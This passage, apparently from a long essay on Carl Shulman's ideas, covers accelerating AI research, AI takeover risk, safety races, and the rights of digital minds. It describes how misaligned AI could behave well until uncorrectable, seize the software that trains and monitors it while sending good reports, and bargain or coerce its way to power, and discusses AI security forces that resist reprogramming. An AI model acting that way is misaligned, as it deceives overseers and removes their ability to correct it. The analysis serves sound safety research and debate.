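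AI companies have since begun to publish figures that bear on Shulman's threshold. The most striking come from Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated rate of improvement drops to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check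 the central judgement.

Public data are harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But the faster rate was constant, which looks like the effect of one good invention. A feedback loop should make the rate increase over time.

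According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in August 2026. An agent's workday is worth less than a person's, though. Humans had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. According to Udinmwen's report on it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

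Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with popular extrapolations from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the extrapolations are 33 times those AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times those it manages inside Google. The AI Futures Project, whose "AI 2027" scenario Naam criticises, shifted towards expecting faster progress. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

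Anthropic, at least, has probably passed Shulman's threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive AI must make researchers for overall AI progress to double. Some of that progress comes from bigger training runs, so software progress must speed up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be four to nine times as productive. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up, she settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelve times.

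That is far more help than Shulman thought necessary for a speed-up of roughly this size. He suggested that doubling researchers' productivity might cut the software doubling time from eight months to four, but under Cotra's square-root rule it would fall only to 5.7 months. If the same rule applies to the worked example, with compute for experiments held fixed, each doubling takes between 0.88 and 0.95 times as long as the last. The process still accelerates, but the whole series of doublings takes roughly 6 to 15 years instead of two. This is probably too pessimistic, because companies keep buying chips and better software means many experiments need less compute. I would most like to know how much less, since that determines whether Shulman's two years are nearly right or several times too short.

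## How likely does he think an AI takeover is, and what could prevent it?

Faster AI research leaves people less time to find out what the resulting systems are trying to do. Shulman's greatest worry about this period of faster research is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of society from human institutions by force or deceit. He doesn't count futures in which people freely decide to share society with AI as takeovers.

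### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) concluded that unless developers deliberately design for it, they can't count on an AI clever enough to take over the world also being wise enough to treat people well, as some people hope. This applied to all three ways they considered it might happen: the AI might treat people well because that serves its other goals, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake.

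The first route keeps an AI kind only while people can monitor, punish and reward it, and they may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Joshua Fox made this point. The third route appeals to those who believe that objective moral facts exist and that anyone who grasps them will feel moved to act on them. The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects this argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. He predicts that a superintelligence would usually keep any goals it had that were bad for humanity, however good its moral judgement.

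Training can also give an AI the wrong motives by accident. Shulman gave Patel the example of human raters who mark down an unwelcome truth about their religion or politics, or who get a tricky statistics puzzle wrong. An AI that is always honest will then score worse than one that is honest only when the raters would catch a lie. The two behave almost identically until they can escape correction. Shulman credits Holden Karnofsky with comparing this to King Lear. Lear gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him, and they treat him badly once he has no power.

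### When an AI would rather cooperate

An AI with bad motives might still decide that a revolt isn't worth the risk. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, started from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals will all want resources. Whether such a system attacks depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with a revolt that might fail. People could therefore reduce the danger by building AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy, and by making believable promises to satisfy them.

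Shulman developed this into a proposal with Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Singularity Institute. In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon imagined an AI that would have an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it revolted, and a 20% chance that people would catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate and receive a modest reward. Suppose the AI values the universe at 1 and both shutdown and a broken promise at 0. If it values the reward at 0.95 and thinks people are 90% likely to keep their word, cooperating is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, more than the 0.8 it expects from revolting. If it thinks people are only 80% likely to keep their word, cooperating is worth 0.76, and it revolts.

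A modest reward can be worth nearly as much as the universe to an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy. If it wants a fixed number of copies of something, and they all fit in a trillionth of the universe, it will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. An AI that wants to fill the universe with copies will take the gamble. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that only a narrow class of AIs would gamble this way and that most goals lead to caution about resources.

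Salamon acknowledged that the bargain fails if the AI becomes so powerful that its chance of winning exceeds the chance that people will keep their promise, and she would not want humanity to depend on it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) revives the idea as an extra line of defence and proposes training AI to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Affordable training has to use small gambles like this, so the caution must carry over to gambles with astronomical stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* studies this transfer in Qwen3-8B, a small open model too weak to attempt a revolt. Even if the training works, the caution makes an AI less useful for work that requires some risk, such as running a company or doing ambitious research.

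### How a takeover could happen

Shulman describes a takeover concretely because he thinks anyone who calls an event likely should be able to sketch how it might go. Patel objected that a weak chess player can't say how a grandmaster will win. Shulman answered that the weak player can still know that grandmasters build a strong position and later convert it into captures.

In Shulman's scenario, people lose control of software first. The tools that train, monitor and restrain AI all run on computers, and computer security is much worse than physical security. If misaligned AI systems gained control of those tools, they could keep doing good work and producing good reports while nobody could correct them. He thinks this early loss could decide the outcome without anyone noticing.

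The AI systems would still lack hard power, the physical ability to enforce decisions, and people could still destroy the data centres. If the systems waited, countries that distrust one another might build automated industries and armies for them, and the armies might eventually ignore human orders. Systems that acted sooner would have to bargain. They could threaten mass casualties and offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Most of the fighters in that conquest were local people who resented their rulers, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too.

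All this requires many AI systems to act together. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman argued that related programs might form something like an ant colony, whose members sacrifice themselves for the whole. Such cohesion would make a united revolt easier, but he thought it could also help solve global coordination problems.

Shulman thinks an AI takeover would be easiest to prevent at the beginning. Large data centres are easy to find, and chips come from a few long supply chains, so governments have a chance to regulate before anything goes wrong. He also doubts that AI propaganda would be overwhelmingly effective, because people resist persuasion.

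### Why he is worried but not despairing

In the 2000s Shulman might have put the chance of a takeover at 10%, partly because he hoped for 40 or 50 years to prepare. In 2023 he told Patel the chance was "one in four or one in five", depending on the day, with a big chance that everyone would die in the process. He acknowledged that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an AI disaster at a few per cent or less. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for an outcome about as bad as human extinction was 5%. Shulman's estimate of takeover risk, unlike his figures for economic growth, doesn't come from a calculation that critics could check, so they can only dispute his reasons.

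Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Shulman used to work, is far more pessimistic and thinks a takeover is at least 95% likely. Shulman rejects that view, though he co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Yudkowsky, Salamon and others.

One reason is that developers can start training against bad motives while AI is still too weak to know when it can get away with something. They can set up situations in which deceit looks safe but isn't, and correct the system whenever it deceives them. They don't need to catch every offence. Human police who solved one crime in a million would deter nobody, but if people check a thousand random samples of an AI's work, training on those samples changes every later copy. Under this training, AIs that were conspiring would have to keep producing whatever people rate most highly, including plans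 for preventing AI revolts.

This doesn't guarantee honesty, since an AI might learn to behave well except when it is certain it won't be caught. Shulman takes some comfort from the fact that many people don't want to take a perfect drug, even though the brain's reward system would register it as the best possible outcome. They have come to care about their children or about the world outside their heads. Training can therefore produce motives other than a desire for reward.

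His other reason is that AI can do much of the alignment research. In 2023, he estimated that a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. If governments required developers to spend at least half of their AI budgets on safety, automated researchers could do the obvious work that people had neglected. These AI researchers wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because people can check many more results than they can produce. For example, people could train an AI to break the security of an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. If the banana appears, they know the security has failed, even if they don't understand how.

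Shulman would rather give this work to many weaker AI systems, each with a small part of the problem, than to a few brilliant ones. He attributes roughly half of humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover to ordinary safety work done in advance, and the other half to this "genuinely terrifying process at the very end".

Checks of this kind work best when success is easy to see, such as when a banana appears on a screen. It is less clear how people would judge a safety proposal that they can't verify with a test. Shulman concedes that researchers can't safely test the most important failure, an AI actually seizing its servers, because they might never recover from it. They have to experiment on weaker systems, where they can undo mistakes, and hope that what they learn carries over. He would accept slower progress to allow more time for this work.

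### A race between teams

Developers may not take that time if they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

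A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

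s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

In the paper's formula, the leader therefore chooses a safety level, s, equal to the lead divided by the enmity (D/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, s is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles s to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

The teams' knowledge of one another also affects the risk. The model draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

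| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position will rarely change who wins by taking slightly more risk, but it bears the extra danger every time it wins. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety sharply to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so the danger is greatest when all of them are weak. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

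Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in the model, including that all teams feel the same enmity and that the race has no intermediate stages. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, readers proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI has to be fairly safe to be useful. That need would weaken the trade-off between safety and speed for faults that customers notice, but not for an AI that behaves well until it has power.

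The model also doesn't support keeping people ignorant of the danger itself, since all the teams in it know exactly how risky their choices are. Shulman told Patel that he wanted experiments to establish how likely AI is to seek control, because governments would find it easier to trust one another if they could see the same danger. The paper also warns that secrecy about capabilities can make agreements harder to reach.

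### When to slow down

In a 2009 conference paper, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", Shulman considered how the prospect of an intelligence explosion might affect arms races and arms control agreements between states. He thinks the case for slowing down is overwhelming if the danger is real, since stretching an intelligence explosion from a few months to two or three years would be a clear gain if it averted a 10% risk of catastrophe.

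In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Shulman told Wiblin in the second of their 2024 interviews that he didn't support it, though he did support a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks a pause is most valuable when AI is automating AI research, because having six months instead of two could then decide whether safety work succeeds. Governments would also have clearer evidence of the danger by then. He argues that an early voluntary pause might use up the willingness to stop, and that the most careful companies would lose ground to the least careful. He views a binding agreement among all the great powers differently. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large blocs with a clear leader, and he thinks a close race between companies might be the worst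 case.

For the time being, Shulman favoured less burdensome measures, such as President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report on powerful new models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Yudkowsky also declined to sign the letter, but because he thought it asked for too little. In "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and warned that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. This is a serious problem for Shulman's plan, which needs people to recognise the right moment and act within months. It is also unclear that an early attempt at a pause would use up the willingness to try again, since a first agreement could create the inspection systems that a later one needs. And if the recent acceleration at Anthropic is real, the period when Shulman thinks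 a pause would be most useful may already be close.

### AI advisers and AI soldiers

AI advice might help governments make better decisions about these risks. Shulman gave Wiblin the example of COVID-19. An AI adviser that everyone knew to be accurate could have told a president how many months deliberate-infection trials would save, which officials would cause delays, and how an earlier vaccine would affect the next election. Local officials in Wuhan could have raised the alarm and cited its advice to protect themselves.

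Wiblin doubted that people would trust such a system. Shulman replied that leaders could act on good advice without convincing everyone, and that even 5% of voters could have a large effect if they used honest forecasts to decide how to vote. Training the forecaster is difficult because there is only one history to learn from. A model that has learned whether there was a recession in 2008 has also learned something about unemployment that year, so asking it to predict that unemployment is no longer a fair test. For questions that no event will settle, such as philosophical ones, Shulman suggests training AI to follow rules of reasoning, since people can check whether it does.

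Rival governments would also have to rule out hidden instructions in each other's models, and Shulman says no current method can do this reliably. He suggests a country could use a weaker model it trusts to cross-examine a stronger one it doesn't, since following an argument is easier than coming up with one.

AI also makes coups easier. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers and police who are willing to obey, and their refusal has often protected democracies. If machines do those jobs, one person who controls their instructions could overthrow a government and perhaps hold power permanently. Shulman wants AI security forces to refuse illegal orders and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Rival parties would audit the systems together, and changing the systems' rules would require a supermajority.

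This proposal conflicts with a common precaution against AI takeover, which is to keep AI easy to correct. Robots that can resist reprogramming already have the hard power a takeover requires, so safety depends on their motives being right, and Shulman accepts that alignment must be solved for the plan to work. Even well-meaning robots would face hard cases, such as some Latin American crises in which the president, the congress and the courts disagreed about who was acting legally and the army picked a side.

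## What does he think humans and digital minds would owe each other?

Shulman's plans for preventing a takeover depend on humans testing AI systems, tricking them and retraining them at will. If some of those systems have interests, this treatment could wrong them. In the first of his 2024 interviews with 80,000 Hours, he said that he expects vast numbers of AIs that are smarter than humans and have desires, and that many of these AIs could have better or worse lives. They might make up "99.9999% of the people in your society", so he thinks how humans treat them matters a great deal.

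In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary. They think engineers could build something like the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "utility monster", which gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose, so that utilitarianism seems to demand that they sacrifice everything to it.

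They distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which would have higher moral status than humans. A super-patient's headache would matter more than yours even if it hurt just as much. A super-beneficiary may have the same moral status as you but more to gain. Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have a higher status than humans, so the paper relies mainly on super-beneficiaries.

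### How a digital mind could gain more than a human

People can copy software in moments, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Each mind may also cost much less to keep, because it needs no food or housing. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. In a shortage, the choice would be between one month of human life and a total of 120 months of digital life. Faster hardware widens the gap, since a mind running at a thousand times human speed has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year.

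Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, but no meal or mating gains it offspring nearly as fast. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance, and without the boredom that wears human pleasures out. In a 2012 blog post, Shulman asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. If the human imbalance comes from our evolutionary history, we can infer little from it about how much of either a computer could produce with the same electricity. Unfortunately, that also means engineers could create misery beyond anything humans have felt.

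Some philosophers think someone's life goes well when it satisfies their preferences. An engineer could give a mind a preference that takes no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Critics may refuse to count silly preferences, but a virtual world could also satisfy ordinary wishes for friendship or knowledge with few resources. Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of. If a utility function u describes what a mind prefers, 1,000,000u describes the same choices, so the mind's choices can't show that it wants something a million times as much as you do.

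Human-sized minds are probably not the most efficient at producing welfare either, since it would be a coincidence if the best size were ours. If a mind that costs 100 times as much as another has only ten times the capacity for welfare, the same money produces ten times as much welfare in 100 small minds as in one big one. If capacity grows faster than cost, a few giant minds produce the most welfare for the money.

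### Why many moral theories would favour them

A simple utilitarian would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and, once humans were no longer useful, let humanity perish. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that widely shared principles lead to a milder version of the problem. If digital minds have at least the moral status of humans, equal votes, equal welfare payments and freedom to reproduce would let a fast-growing digital majority control the government and its budget.

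One way to avoid a duty to create super-beneficiaries is to say that morality gives us reason to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. But a strict version of this view also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, and it doesn't settle what we would owe super-beneficiaries once they exist.

David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two claims. A super-beneficiary is an individual who gains more than a human, but a huge population could outweigh humanity without containing any super-beneficiaries. The distinction matters to philosophers who deny that many small benefits can add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. The objection works against the argument from copying, but not against the others. In the energy example, each digital mind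 would gain a year of life and the human only a month, so the mind has the stronger claim even in a one-to-one comparison.

### What happens when every copy gets an income

Shulman explained to Patel why a basic income for every mind would break down. For illustration, suppose a country of ten million people shares out $1 trillion a year from taxes on natural resources, so everyone gets $100,000. If digital minds that cost $100 a year to run and can copy themselves for free also qualify, each new copy's share would cover its running cost until there are 10 billion recipients. Reaching that number takes only about ten doublings. Everyone would then get $100, which is enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human.

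A bigger fund would only postpone this. With $2 trillion, the population stops growing at 20 billion minds, and each still gets $100. If better computers cut the upkeep to $1, a $1 trillion fund ends up split among a trillion minds, with $1 each. This happens even if most minds don't want to multiply, because a few that do will soon outnumber the rest.

One remedy Shulman discussed with Patel is to require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth. This protects living standards, but it could forbid creating minds whose lives would be far better than ours, just because they would lower the average. Alternatively, families or countries could keep their own resources and choose between many poor members and a few rich ones. Groups that made many copies would then impoverish only themselves, but this doesn't work alongside continuous global redistribution.

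He told 80,000 Hours that people could also give existing humans an endowment that no later government may tax away. That protection would have to be extremely durable, because if AIs run a million times as fast as humans, their society goes through a million years of subjective time in one calendar year.

Voting has the same weakness as the basic income, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. To check that such rules don't discriminate against digital minds, they ask whether we would accept the same rules for ourselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden debris, we would probably introduce quotas or make parents post a bond.

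### A bargain between the two populations

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's future resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness would find the third about 99.99% as good as the second. They think it could be over 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because 0.01% would make humanity astronomically rich. Shulman estimates that the solar energy available in the rest of the solar system is about 2 billion times what reaches the Earth, and 0.01% of that is about four billion times the energy humanity uses now.

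The 90% is a guess about what people want. It suits someone who wants health, comfort and a long life, since each further billion adds little to these, but not someone who wants to fill the universe with their descendants.

Compromise is easier when the parties want different things. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians don't care where or when happiness occurs, so they could take distant galaxies in the far future and leave nearby resources to people who want to use them. In a 2012 post, Shulman considered how few resources a civilisation would need to spread happiness as it expanded through space. He also has a reason not to rely on a single moral theory. In "Which Consequentialism?" (2009), he and two co-authors warned that theories which judge actions by their results can diverge enormously when an AI applies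 them.

The *Propositions* suggest several minimum shares for humanity and state that the case for a share gets weaker as the share gets larger. One is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources per person, or about 0.0008% in total for 8 billion people. Another is 10% for humanity as a whole. They also recommend giving religious values some influence, benefiting animals, and putting great weight on preventing severe suffering.

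Keeping such a bargain is harder than making it, because one side will soon be far stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and will design later minds to want the same.

### Ownership and manufactured consent

The law treats AI systems as property, which Shulman called "a scary default" for beings as capable as people. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody should force AIs to work when they would prefer not to, or make AIs that wish they had never existed. But he doesn't think legal rights would be enough. A company could give an AI wages and a vote, then program it to hand back all its wages and to vote the way the company wants. The AI's rights would then only make the company more powerful. The *Propositions* also oppose creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

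The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI probe built to fly into the Sun for science and to love doing so. He is torn, and thinks that anyone who creates a being of human intelligence should make it value its own life. Shulman suspects that this view is too parochial, because evolution made humans care so much about survival and status. If the probe has a backup, it may lose only its most recent memories. He also mentions sheepdogs, which people bred to love herding. Stopping a sheepdog from herding would be cruel, but it is less clear that breeding it was wrong.

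The bargain between humans and digital minds requires designing the minds to consent to it. Shulman and Bostrom defend this by arguing that programmers have to give an AI some motives, so they may as well choose good ones, and that respect for humans could be a small addition to its motives that causes no inner conflict. This defence is reasonable when the minds have good lives, but less reassuring if their makers also decide what counts as a good life.

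An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily be better for digital minds. Shulman points out that the AIs in charge could also create whatever minds served their purposes, such as mining robots that suffer whenever they miss a speck of dust.

### Doubts about consciousness and early rights

All this assumes that a computer can have a mind that matters. Bostrom and Shulman think the right computation produces consciousness on any hardware. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding a word, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. In his best-known reply, David Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, and it would be strange if their experience faded without their noticing. This is a better argument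 that brain emulations would be conscious than that chatbots are, because chatbots don't reproduce the brain's workings.

Shulman concedes that a chatbot playing Darth Vader is more like an improvising actor than Vader, and that a chatbot's statements about its feelings mostly reflect its training. He expects researchers, with AI's help, to explain these systems well enough to settle most of the question. Until then, he wants companies to say what evidence would ever persuade them that an AI's preferences count.

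Other critics worry that people will grant rights too soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that AI which merely seems conscious will lead people to campaign for its rights, and that companies should avoid building it. Schwitzgebel warns that people could either sacrifice real human interests for machines that aren't conscious or mistreat beings that deserve full rights. Shulman accepts that a strict rule against any possible wrong to AIs would end AI research as we know it, because developers constantly create and delete copies of their models. He looks for measures that protect possible minds without sacrificing much else.

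The *Propositions* accordingly recommend modest steps and call government regulation premature. Developers should store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems, perhaps for 0.1% of the cost of running them. That would let them restrict a potentially dangerous AI now and compensate it later. The largest organisations should make someone responsible for the interests of digital minds. To set a precedent, at least one should change a real system out of concern for its welfare, even if the philosophical grounds are doubtful.

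Anthropic has since done something close to all three. It hired a researcher to work on model welfare in 2024, and in August 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. That is less than Bostrom and Shulman wanted, because the weights don't record what happened to any particular running copy.

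*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like a Universal Declaration of Human Rights adapted for a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. The copying problem supports this criticism, since allocating votes and incomes requires counting individuals. But Shulman had considered stranger arrangements in "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms" (2010), a paper on the ant-like colonies that copied minds might form. The threat of prison or death wouldn't deter a self-sacrificing member of such a group, so the *Propositions* suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at its creators.

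### Values that never change

Minds this loyal could also preserve a political order. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Lock-in happens when an important feature of the future goes from uncertain to largely settled.

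The institution would first have to preserve its values. A stored mind that understood the intentions behind a written constitution could answer questions that its drafters never considered and the text doesn't cover. Copies can also correct one another's errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corrupting a piece of data, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100,000.

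Its AI staff might still change their values as they learned new things. To prevent this, the institution could wake a fresh copy of the original mind to judge hard cases. If it also had loyal AI soldiers and no serious rivals, it would avoid the foreign defeats, leaders' deaths and army rebellions that have brought down past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it.

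The authors claim only that such an institution is feasible. They assume that people have solved alignment and that most of the world's economic and military power supports the project. They can't rule out every way values might drift, and they think alien civilisations are the thing most likely to disrupt a plan lasting trillions of years.

People might also lock in their own beliefs too early. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that few would buy an AI that openly lied to them, but many might ask one to protect their faith or politics from doubt. In a dictatorship, officials could compete to prove their loyalty this way. The Soviet Union changed partly because Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power while privately thinking much of the system was terrible, and AI that strengthened and measured loyalty might keep someone like him from rising. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's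 understanding of the world.

He also thinks a free society will need some permanent rules. He told Patel that democracy can't last a billion years if one election in 50 produces a dictator who programs the police to obey him forever. At those odds, democracy has a 36% chance of surviving 50 elections and about a 1 in 25,000 chance of surviving 500. Fast digital minds make the problem urgent, because if they run a thousand times as fast as humans and fight a major war every thousand subjective years, humans will face one every year.

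Bostrom and Shulman therefore recommend making few permanent choices early and protecting people's ability to reflect and change their minds. But even a permanent ban on dictatorship would need enforcers that nobody could reprogram, and a dictator would want enforcers like that too.
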